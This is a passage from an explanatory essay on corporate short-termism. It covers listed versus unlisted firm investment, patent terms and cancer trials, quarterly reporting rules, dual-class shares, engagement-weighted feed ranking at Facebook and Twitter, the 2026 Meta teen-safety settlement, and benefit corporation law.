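The results apply less well to large technology companies because the database did not record research spending and most of the listed companies in the matched sample were small. The largest tenth of listed companies responded to new opportunities more strongly than the unlisted companies did.

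In *Investment differences between public and private firms*, Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) used tax returns from a representative sample of all American corporations, which allowed them to include research spending. They found that listed and unlisted companies invested similar amounts in physical capital, but listed companies spent roughly 50% more on research, relative to their assets, than comparable unlisted ones. Stronger pressure over earnings reduced this lead but did not eliminate it.

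In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (2018), members of the same team reported that research took up 17 percentage points more of a company's investment budget after it listed. Listing may not be the cause of the extra research, because, as they noted, a company about to expand its research might list to pay for it. That would still count in favour of stock markets, since they would be paying for research that might otherwise be hard to fund.

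Even a patient owner can lack the money to invest, as the gas industry also shows. In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, Gilje and Taillard (2016) examined 74,670 American natural gas projects. When new opportunities required a lot of capital, unlisted companies did not drill more, but sold the projects to listed companies.

These findings conflict on physical investment, perhaps partly because the samples differ. The research findings are more compatible than they first appear, because Feldman and colleagues measured how much companies spent, while Bernstein measured how often other inventors built on the results. A listed company could spend more on research but choose safer projects, then buy riskier ideas once someone else has shown that they work. On this evidence, a listing seems to change the kind of research a company does more than it reduces the amount. This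 is a narrower criticism than the usual one, but it still matters if the safer projects are also less useful.

### Patents can shorten horizons too

A company may avoid slow projects for reasons that have nothing to do with its shareholders. Patents usually last 20 years from the application, and a drug company normally applies before it has finished testing the drug. If the tests take 5 years, the company has about 15 years of protected sales. If they take 14, it has about 6. (American law can give back some of the lost time, but not all of it.)

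A cancer trial often has to run until researchers can tell whether patients live longer. That may take a year or two for a late-stage cancer, but it can take much longer for an early-stage cancer or a drug to prevent cancer. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in 2015 that companies ran fewer trials for cancers whose patients survived longer. The pattern was different for blood cancers, where regulators often accept an earlier sign of success, such as a change in blood counts. This suggests that the wait itself discouraged research.

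The three economists considered both impatient companies and the fixed patent term as explanations. The patent term would be a sufficient explanation by itself. During a slow trial, an unlisted drug company with endlessly patient owners loses the same years of protected sales as a listed one, even though patients go on benefiting from the drug after the patent expires. In the earlier example, a slow trial would turn a Project B that pays 12 into one that pays much less. Longer protection for slow trials or earlier measures of success might help with this, but making shareholders more patient would not.

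Some later data seem to point the other way, but they do little to show that a long wait has no effect on companies' choices. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a study of cancer trials in the least developed countries, found that companies mainly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer. Patients with three of these live fairly long. About 72% of those with stage III breast cancer survive five years, as do 99% of those with stage III prostate cancer. Companies showed less interest in stomach and liver cancer, which have much lower survival. Breast and prostate cancer are also very common in rich countries, where the companies make most of their money, and a big market can outweigh a long wait.

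### Would fewer reports help?

If quarterly earnings cause the pressure, reporting less often might ease it. The United States came close to testing this between 1950 and 1970, when companies moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports. *Frequent financial reporting and managerial myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) compared changes in investment at companies that began reporting more often with changes at other companies over the same period. More frequent reporting was associated with a drop in yearly investment of about 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets, depending on the measure, which is large given that the companies normally invested about 9%. Efficiency and sales growth later declined too, which makes it less likely that the companies were only cutting waste.

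A more recent test in Britain had a different result. Britain required listed companies to issue quarterly reports from 2007 and dropped the rule in 2014. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found in 2017 that neither change significantly affected investment. Most companies kept reporting quarterly after the requirement ended.

The two results may both be right. The British rule was milder, since it let companies describe their recent trading in words instead of publishing full quarterly accounts. The American study examined a stricter rule, but in a period when investors had far fewer other sources of information. In *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, a laboratory experiment on investment decisions, frequent reports made people somewhat more short-termist and did not reduce the overinvestment that occurred when reports were rare.

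The British result is probably the better guide to what would happen if the United States relaxed its rule today. On 5 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock market, proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter (SEC, 2026). Companies of any size that now file quarterly reports could choose this, according to a guide by the law firm Goodwin (2026). President Trump had recommended a change in September 2025. Ho (2026) reports that the commission's chairman, Paul Atkins, also saw the change as a way to encourage more companies to list.

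Many investors objected. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reported that the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, and two groups that represent or certify financial advisers warned that the change would widen information gaps and raise costs for clients. The campaign site Keep It Quarterly, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), counted more than 200,000 public comments by August, 99% of them opposed. Because a campaign helped to gather these comments, they are a poor measure of the rule's merits, but they suggest that a company that stopped quarterly reports might annoy its shareholders. The proposal was apparently still pending at the start of December 2026.

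Companies can relieve some of the pressure without a new rule by stopping their earnings guidance to analysts. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, executives whose companies gave a lot of guidance put the chance of taking the profitable project at 56% if it would make them miss analysts' forecasts, compared with 64% at companies that gave little. Several finance chiefs called guidance a necessary evil.

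### The sceptics, and spending on AI

Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, has pointed out that critics have made this complaint since around 1980. He argues that if American companies had neglected the long term for all that time, their profits should have suffered by now, but profits have been high. Mark Roe, the Harvard law professor who questioned the lessons of the Ford case, adds that corporate research spending has risen in the United States and that investors have put very high prices on companies whose big profits lay far in the future, such as Amazon in its early decades.

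Kaplan's argument is strong against the claim that short-termism is ruining American companies, but weaker against the claim that they neglect social benefit, because profits measure private returns. A company could drop every project that mostly benefited other people and still report excellent profits for forty years. High profits can also come from weak competition. Roe's point about research is limited in a similar way, because total spending doesn't show which projects companies turned down.

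Sceptics can also point to spending on AI. In 2025 and 2026 Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together invested hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it in data centres for AI, without knowing when or whether they would recover the money. All four are listed and report every quarter, so their spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that shareholders never tolerate large, risky long-term investments.

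However, the spending is not a very direct test of the mechanism. A company spreads the cost of a data centre over the years it expects to use it, so a dollar spent on buildings and chips lowers this quarter's earnings much less than a dollar spent on researchers' salaries. Many investors were also enthusiastic about AI and had reason to worry about any large technology company that stayed out. Under the theory of short-termism, companies neglect projects that investors cannot see or do not believe in, and AI data centres were among the most visible projects in the world. The four companies were also extremely profitable when the boom began, so they could pay for much of the work themselves. A smaller company with an obscure idea and a weak quarter would probably have less support from investors and less money of its own to spend.

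The boom therefore rules out a sweeping version of the critics' claim, but not the narrower one. It also provides little evidence about whether data centres were the most useful thing to build.

### Google's founders and their extra votes

Some founders have tried to raise money on the stock market without accepting its pressure for short-term earnings. When Google sold shares to the public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote to prospective shareholders that Google did not intend to become a conventional company. They promised that short-term earnings pressure would not keep them from risky projects, and said they would not give quarterly forecasts. They compared a management team distracted by short-term targets to "a dieter stepping on a scale every half hour". They also said that Google would do good things for the world even if that meant giving up some short-term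 gains.

Dual-class shares, some of which carry more votes than others, made these promises easier to keep. The public bought Google shares with one vote each, while the founders and other insiders held shares with ten. A group holding ten-vote shares needs to own only about 9.1% of the company to have a majority of the votes. The letter told new investors that they would share in Google's economic future but have little influence over its strategy. Facebook adopted a similar structure before it listed in 2012. When the AI company Anthropic listed in 2026, its co-founders kept just over half the votes on most matters, though a separate trust elects most of the board.

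Extra votes protect founders from dismissal and hostile takeovers. This protection could be valuable if Bernstein is right that chief executives who are harder to dismiss preserve more of a company's inventiveness.

Dual-class shares give only partial protection, however, because the share price can still fall, making it harder to raise money or to keep employees who are paid partly in shares. In October 2022 the shares of Meta, formerly Facebook, fell by about a quarter in a day, partly because investors disliked its heavy spending on virtual reality. Nobody could dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, who held most of the votes, but the company announced 11,000 job cuts two weeks later. Extra votes also don't prevent inventors from leaving once they are rich. Google warned in its prospectus that many senior managers and key employees might not have "sufficient financial incentives to stay with us".

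Shareholders also lose their main protection against a founder who is wrong. A founder with a majority of the votes can pursue a project for ten years whether it is brilliant or hopeless, and outsiders may be unable to tell which until the money is gone.

Above all, giving founders extra votes remedies only impatience. Founders may care about benefits they cannot charge for and harms they do not pay for, as Page and Brin had said they did. But Google already earned nearly all its revenue from advertising in 2004, and their extra votes did not change what advertisers would pay for.

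## How advertising made engagement the goal, from 1998 to the 2026 Meta settlement

Google's founders criticized advertising-funded search engines in 1998, six years before they sold shares to the public. They were then doctoral students at Stanford with a prototype search engine. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) explained how the prototype worked and included a short appendix on advertising, which was already the main business model for commercial search engines. Brin and Page expected engines funded this way to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

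When someone searched Brin and Page's prototype for "cellular phone", the first result was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. A search engine that sold advertisements to phone companies would have trouble justifying that result to them. Brin and Page had also noticed that a major search engine did not show a large airline's home page in searches for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement for that name, which it would not have needed if the search had worked. Brin and Page argued that the better a search engine is, the fewer advertisements people need, although companies with something new to sell will always pay for attention. Users would rarely notice a subtle bias, since even experts find search engines hard to judge. They therefore wanted at least one competitive search engine to be transparent and academic.

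Google began selling advertisements in 2000. It labelled them, kept them apart from the ordinary results and soon favoured the ones that people clicked on, which gave it a reason to show relevant ones. For years this seemed to answer the founders' warning, as long as users could easily switch to another search engine. In 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He cited a 2020 internal study that found Google would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. The study does not show that Google did so, but it suggests that fear of losing users would have done little to stop it.

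Social media companies have a stronger reason to keep people using their products than search companies do. A search ends when the user finds the right page, but a feed can continue indefinitely, and the company can put an advertisement between any two posts. Suppose a user spends an hour a day on an app and sees an advertisement every two minutes, and advertisers pay $10 per thousand views. The user brings in 30 cents a day. Ten more minutes would bring in another 5 cents, whether the user enjoys or regrets them. These companies therefore closely track engagement, which is measured use of a product, such as time spent, clicks, replies and return visits.

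Subscriptions weaken the link between use and revenue, because a subscriber pays the same for one hour as for thirty. Some link remains, because people who hardly use a service tend to cancel.

### How software ranks a feed

A user's friends, groups and followed accounts produce far more posts than anyone could read, so software has to choose. For each post, it estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions, such as liking it or commenting on it. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

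score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + (w₃ × p₃) + …

where p is the probability of an action and w is its weight. In April 2023 Twitter's system made ten such predictions, including whether the user would retweet, reply, watch an embedded video or linger for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In the code that Twitter published that spring, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5.

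The weights matter a great deal. Here are two posts competing for the top of one person's feed, with made-up probabilities:

| Action | Weight | Chance for a cousin's holiday photo | Chance for a stranger's political insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 5% |
| Angry reaction | 5 | 0% | 10% |
| Long comment | 30 | 1% | 5% |
| **Score** | | **0.60** | **2.05** |

The insult comes first even if this person would rather see the photo and would say so if asked, mostly because there is a 5% chance that the person will stop to argue with it. If every action had a weight of 1, the photo would come first, with a score of 0.31 to the insult's 0.20.

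The company could also ask people what they want to see. Suppose the software predicts a 60% chance that this user would call the photo worth seeing and a 20% chance for the insult. If the company added that prediction to the formula with a weight above about 3.6, the photo would come first. But few users answer surveys, while every user produces clicks, so the software has far less data for predicting survey answers than for predicting clicks.

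Companies usually choose between ranking formulas by testing them on different groups of users and comparing how much each group uses the app and comes back. This gives users some protection, because people will eventually leave a feed they come to hate. Meta's own analysts reported in 2022 that when Facebook sent people far fewer notifications, they visited less at first but had more than made up the loss after a year. A company that judged the change after a few weeks would have dropped it. In cases like this, longer tests would benefit both users and the company.

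### Facebook changes its weights

The weights in the table are roughly those that Facebook adopted in 2018. That January, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and the shares fell by more than 4% the next day. He held most of the shareholder votes, so he could ignore the fall.

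The Wall Street Journal published the point system in 2021, using documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. A like earned one point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face earned five, and a substantial comment earned thirty, with adjustments for how well the people knew each other. In the documents, Facebook's researchers reported that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments. Staff at one Polish party estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Some employees proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that its software predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it materially reduced interactions.

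At least one improvement did not have this drawback. According to The Washington Post, Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and overall activity did not fall. The earlier weight had apparently done harm without earning the company anything.

In another experiment, which The New York Times reported in 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", then trained software to push the bad ones down the feed. It worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The company adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

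Facebook said the leaked documents gave an incomplete picture, and journalists did choose which ones to write about. But the last experiment gives outsiders about as direct a view as they are likely to get of a company choosing between its own gain and its estimate of what was good for other people.

### Do users want what the ranking shows them?

A defender could reply that people click on what they like. To test this, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking system would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

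The tweets chosen by the ranking system were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings normally vary). They expressed much more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also left readers feeling somewhat worse about their political opponents.

Participants slightly preferred the system's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but when the tweets were political, they preferred the alternative by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to whether people wanted the political tweets it showed them.

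Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the tweets that each participant said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. If a company simply gave people what they asked for, then, it might make them happier without making politics any healthier. (The researchers could reorder only about twenty tweets per person, and a platform with millions to choose from might do better.)

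The audit looked at each user's feed at one moment, while other experiments have looked for lasting effects. In late 2020 Meta let a team of academics give thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the apps, but the team found no significant change in how they felt about the opposing political party.

Two more recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find political effects. In one that Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues published in 2025, a browser extension reordered the feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. People who saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or contempt for democracy felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

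In the other, Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and published the results in 2026. Users who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues. Users who switched away from it did not move the other way. The ranked feed had led people to follow new political accounts, which they kept following after switching away from it. This may explain why the earlier Meta study found so little, since its participants had spent years with a ranked feed before the researchers turned it off. Neither switch changed how people felt about the other party.

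Together, these experiments show that ranking for engagement can change what people see and sometimes what they think. They do not support the claim that feeds are the main cause of political division.

### What people would pay to keep an app, or to be rid of it

In a study published in 2020, the economists Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid a random group of Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, and people spent more time watching television and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised views and were a little happier, by 0.09 standard deviations. After the four weeks, they went back to Facebook but used it about a fifth less than before.

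That comparison included only people willing to quit for $102, so the heaviest users may differ. In a much larger study released in 2025, Allcott and many co-authors followed about 35,000 people before the 2020 election and found that mood improved even less, by 0.06 standard deviations from leaving Facebook and 0.04 from leaving Instagram.

Self-control problems partly explain why so few people leave social media, even if leaving makes them happier. Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song tracked about 2,000 Android users and offered some of them an optional tool for limiting their own time on particular apps. People with the tool cut their use by 16% on average, which suggests that some of them wanted to cut down. The researchers estimated in 2022 that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, though the figure depends on their model of habits and temptation. Advertisers pay the same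 rate for this unwanted time as for the rest.

Another part of the reason is that other people use the apps. In 2023 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok while everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college to leave, themselves included. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $10.

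One person can consistently give both answers. If a month in which nobody on campus uses TikTok is worth $0 to a student, a month in which everyone uses it is worth −$28. Quitting alone would leave the student another $59 worse off, at −$87, because the jokes and gossip would carry on without them. Each student therefore has a good reason to stay on an app that the average student would pay to get rid of. The amounts are rough, because four weeks is a short time and the students may not have believed that a whole campus would log off. Those problems are less likely to explain why students would want payment to quit alone but would pay for everyone to quit.

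These results seem to clash with some famous estimates of how much people value free services. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) found that the median Facebook user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month. For a year without a whole type of service, the median American wanted these amounts:

| Service | Payment wanted for a year without it |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
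| Email | $8,414 |
| Online maps | $3,648 |
| Social media | $322 |

The choices about whole types of service were hypothetical, so the figures are uncertain, especially the larger ones. Even so, defenders of advertising can fairly say that it paid for search and maps, which people value enormously and get for free.

The two kinds of study are compatible because they measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked how much money people would want to leave a service while others stayed, so the answers include compensation for missing what everyone else is doing. Their $48 for Facebook is close to the $47 that Bursztyn's students wanted to leave Instagram by themselves. This hardly matters for a search engine or Google Maps, because people don't feel left out when others use them. High valuations are therefore weak evidence that social media benefits its users as a group, but much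 stronger evidence that search does.

A service can also be valuable and still be worse than it could easily be. Someone may want $48 to give up Facebook because it keeps them in touch with relatives, yet dislike half the posts it ranks highest. Critics of engagement ranking need only show that different weights would serve people better, and the Twitter audit supports them, at least on political posts.

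### The verdict and the settlement

In the United States, courts acted on such complaints before Congress did. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their products negligently and had given no adequate warning of the danger to children, as Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls* reports. The plaintiff was a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. The jury awarded $6 million, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, and Meta said it would appeal. The sum was trivial for either company, but the trial was a test case for hundreds of similar claims.

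A bigger trial opened in Oakland on August 18. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing features that drove compulsive use by children, hiding the risks and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company put profit before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. He said of Meta that if users step away, "they are not going to make any money" (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The four states wanted roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to Calvert (2026), a technology policy scholar at the American Enterprise Institute.

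Meta settled on August 26 with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment the same day. Texas made a separate deal for $1 billion, and Florida and New Mexico did not join the multistate settlement.

The main limits apply by default to users under 18, and only a parent can lift them. They become stricter if Meta's rivals accept similar ones:

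| Term | From the start | If rivals adopt similar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across Facebook and Instagram | 1 hour on each app |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long Meta must keep both | 5 years | 10 years |
| Meta's payments to the states, over ten years | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

According to Meta (2026), the stricter daily limit applies to each app separately, so a teenager who already divides two hours evenly between Facebook and Instagram would not have to cut back. Private messages are exempt from both limits. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, mute most notifications during school hours and let teenagers choose a non-personalised feed.

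An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years, with access to staff, systems and raw data. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026) in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. They quote Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, who expects the states to have to keep the reports confidential, which would leave parents unable to judge the results.

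The guaranteed payments come to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The time limits could matter more to the business, since they cut the number of advertisements a teenager can see. But the settlement leaves the ranking formula unchanged unless a teenager or parent chooses the other feed, and it does not address infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so that the user never reaches the end. Béjar told PBS that this was like allowing someone two hours of cigarettes a day.

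Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health across the population, though it saw both risks and benefits for individuals. The experiments on feeds and deactivation mostly tested adults. A verdict about one plaintiff, or a settlement by a company that wanted to end a trial, cannot resolve the scientific question.

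### Why Meta's payment depends on its rivals

Meta says that teenagers who hit a limit on one app move to another. For example, if a teenager spends three hours a day on Instagram and one on TikTok, a two-hour limit on Instagram removes an hour. If 45 minutes of that hour went to TikTok, Instagram could show the teenager a third fewer advertisements and TikTok 75% more, but the teenager's total time on the two apps would fall by only 15 minutes. If both apps had a one-hour limit, the total would fall from four hours to two, unless the teenager found a third app.

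The evidence is mixed on whether people who use one social media platform less switch to others. Adults whom Allcott and colleagues paid to leave Facebook in 2018 did not move to other social media. But in a later experiment by Meta's expert, people who cut back on Facebook and Instagram moved much of that time to YouTube and TikTok. In 2025, federal judge James Boasberg rejected the government's claim that Meta was a monopoly, partly because of that experiment. The later evidence is probably more relevant to teenagers now, though Meta had an interest in both findings.

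If Meta is right, a company that acts alone to protect teenagers gives up revenue and achieves little. Zuckerberg controls Meta's shareholder votes, but he can't stop teenagers from using TikTok. A rule that binds every rival would avoid this problem, as would a tax on all digital advertising.

The settlement is meant to create such a rule by giving the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals. The states receive roughly the last $5 billion only if those rivals accept equivalent limits and pay comparable sums. The limits can come from a settlement, a new law or verified voluntary compliance. If another similar app attracts at least 5 million teenagers who spend at least half an hour a day on it for four months, the condition may no longer count as met.

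Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls this a bounty that a company pays state officials to impose rules on its competitors, and has found no precedent for it. The 1998 tobacco settlement had a related feature. It let cigarette companies pay less if they lost customers to firms that had not signed, unless states passed laws making those firms pay too. On a more cynical reading, Meta may have agreed to a larger headline figure than it expected to pay. According to Daily Journal, Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the conditions would ever be met, because the rivals were not parties to the case.

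In September, TikTok settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other states settle too. Keller calls TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak compared to Meta's". Meta's settlement entitles it to equal treatment from any state that gives a competitor better terms on comparable claims, so a weak agreement with one company could loosen the rules for both.

### The objection from free speech

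Blocking teenagers from Instagram at 1 a.m. also cuts off their access to lawful speech there. The First Amendment prevents American legislatures from imposing many such limits, and Keller argues that settlements let states get around it. Companies and officials negotiate in private, and the users who lose access, including children, have no real chance to challenge the result. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, calls the Meta settlement "jawboning", meaning that officials press a middleman to restrict speech they could not restrict themselves.

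Verdicts can have a similar effect without any official asking for it. If juries might award millions to people harmed by what they saw, a cautious platform could remove discussions of eating disorders or suicide that help some readers, because it might have to pay damages for leaving them up and gets little of the benefit.

The states reply that they sued over product design and deception, not lawful opinions. This argument is strongest for the night block and the time limits, which apply regardless of a post's content. Meta also had the means to defend itself and chose to settle mid-trial. But its choice does not help the teenagers, who did not agree to the limits.

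The reply is weaker for changes to the ranking itself, which Béjar and other critics most want. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show. The majority expressly did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behavior.

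## Benefit corporations since 2010: how the legal form works and what it has changed

The Meta settlement restricts a company from outside, but a company's owners can also choose to widen its aims by making it a benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must consider the public as well as the shareholders. Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in April 2010. B Lab, a nonprofit that promotes socially minded business, pressed other states to follow, and many based their laws on a model act. Delaware created its own version, the public benefit corporation (PBC), in 2013. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2024–2025* (2025) counted 41 states with such a law, plus the District of Columbia, but no other state had passed one in the previous four years. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both Delaware PBCs.

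### Etsy and the B Corp certificate

People often confuse benefit corporations with B Corps. A benefit corporation has a legal status under state law, while a B Corp has a certificate from B Lab, and a company can have either without the other. For years, a company earned the certificate by scoring at least 80 out of 200 on B Lab's assessment of how it treated workers, customers, communities and the environment. In 2025 B Lab replaced the total score with minimum standards on each topic, so a good record on one topic can no longer make up for a bad record on another.

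Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, earned B Lab certification in 2012 and listed on the stock market in 2015 as an ordinary Delaware corporation. In May 2017, after a loss and public criticism from a hedge fund, the board replaced the chief executive, and the company soon cut more than a fifth of its staff. B Lab's rules required Etsy to become a public benefit corporation to stay certified. The new management declined, and Etsy gave up its certification at the end of the year.

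The certificate could not have restrained the investors, because it gave nobody a legal claim on the company. It is harder to say whether the public lost anything. Etsy angered many sellers in 2018 by raising its commission from 3.5% to 5%, but sales on the site roughly tripled between 2017 and 2020, helped by the pandemic.

### What Delaware asks of a PBC

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the company's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Almost any good effect on people other than the shareholders qualifies, including artistic, medical, religious and technological ones, and so does reducing a harm. A company can therefore choose something it would have done anyway. Veeva, which sells software to drug companies, chose to create high-quality jobs and to help make the industries it serves more productive, a service its customers already pay for.

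The directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The law does not assign weights to these three. Yosifon writes that directors are instructed "to do ethics" rather than maths. If Project A would pay the company 10, and Project B would pay it 2 and give everyone else 30, a PBC's board could choose B and accept 8 less. It could also choose A, on the grounds that the company needs the money to survive.

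A director who makes such a choice has strong legal protection. The decision satisfies the director's duties if it is informed, free of conflicts of interest and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors also have some protection from damages. Delaware companies commonly excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but they cannot excuse bad faith or disloyalty. In a PBC, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for this purpose, unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter says otherwise. The original law, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, only let companies write this protection into their charters, but since 2020 it has been automatic.

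Yosifon thinks this leaves PBC directors freer than ordinary ones. An ordinary director who sets up no system for monitoring the company's main operations can be liable for bad faith. A PBC director would apparently escape liability for a similar failure in balancing interests, which is the board's central task.

The company must send its shareholders a progress statement at least every two years. The board sets the objectives, chooses how to measure them, reports the facts and assesses the results. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, though its charter can require both. Michael Dorff, a law professor whose work Yosifon cites, examined the regulatory filings of several listed PBCs and found that none explained in meaningful detail how its board would balance profit against its public purpose.

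Requiring publication may not help much by itself. J. Haskell Murray, another law professor, looked for the public reports of 100 benefit corporations in states that required such reports, and found in 2015 that fewer than one in ten had complied. Many benefit corporations are very small, and some owners may not have known about the requirement. They also had little to fear, since few states punish a company for failing to report.

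### Who can enforce the duty

Anyone who owns even one share of an ordinary company can sue its directors on the company's behalf. To enforce a PBC's duty to balance, a shareholder or group of shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed and worth more than $100 million, shares worth $2 million are enough.

| Value of the company | Shares needed to sue if it is unlisted | Shares needed to sue if it is listed |
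|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $2 million |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million |

In a listed company worth $1 trillion, $2 million buys 0.0002% of the shares. A stock market listing therefore makes this duty far easier to enforce, although critics usually blame listing for making companies neglect the public. A charity or pension fund could hold such a stake in order to sue. It would need to have owned shares when the board made the decision, as is generally required in suits on a company's behalf.

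Members of the public cannot sue directors for neglecting the public benefit. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. If a PBC that promised affordable medicine in its charter tripled its prices, its patients could not sue the directors for breaking that promise. They could still sue over fraud or a dangerous drug, as customers of any company can. The statute also gives no role to the state's attorney general, although attorneys general supervise charities.

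Berle told Dodd in 1932 that he would loosen managers' duty to shareholders only in return for enforceable duties to someone else. Delaware has loosened that duty for benefit corporations, but shareholders are still the only people who can enforce the new duties. Some may care enough about the public benefit to sue, but most bought their shares to make money, and a successful suit might lower their value.

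### Other versions of the form

The model act is stricter on paper. A company formed under it must pursue a general public benefit, measure its performance against an outside standard, and publish a report every year. The act defines general public benefit as a material positive effect on society and the environment as a whole. Both shareholders and directors can sue, and the company can give the same right to anyone it names in its articles, such as a group of customers. Founders could use this option to give the public some power of enforcement, but the act does not require it.

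Nevada's law closely follows the model legislation. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Annual benefit report* requires a board that thinks the company failed to pursue its public benefit during the year to describe how. Under *"Benefit enforcement proceeding" defined*, a missing report is itself a ground for a suit. But *Actions or claims against benefit corporations, directors or officers* (2022) allows only the company, or someone acting on its behalf, to bring one. The company never has to pay damages for failing to create the benefit, though a court can make it pay the plaintiff's costs if it broke the law without justification. Giving up benefit corporation status can also be easy. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024.

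France created an equivalent, the *société à mission* or mission company, in 2019. The company writes social and environmental goals into its articles, and a committee that includes at least one employee monitors progress toward them. An independent body checks the results at least every two years and publishes its opinion. If the company falls short, a public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to stop it from calling itself a mission company. Delaware law gives outsiders no such right, though the French remedy is limited to removing the label.

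The food company Danone became the first listed mission company in June 2020, with more than 99% of shareholders' votes. Its chairman and chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, told them they had toppled a statue of Milton Friedman. Danone's shares then fell by about a quarter over the year, while its rival Nestlé's held up much better. That November Faber announced up to 2,000 job cuts. Two investment funds, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, campaigned for new leadership, and the board removed him in March 2021.

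Both funds said they objected to Danone's performance and to one person holding both top jobs, not to its social goals, and Danone remained a mission company after Faber left. The legal form did not protect Faber once shareholders had lost patience, but it was never designed to. Shareholders elect the board of a mission company or a PBC just as they do in any other company. Faber's departure therefore shows a limit of the form, although critics of mission companies often treat it as proof that the form is useless.

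### Joining, leaving and raising money

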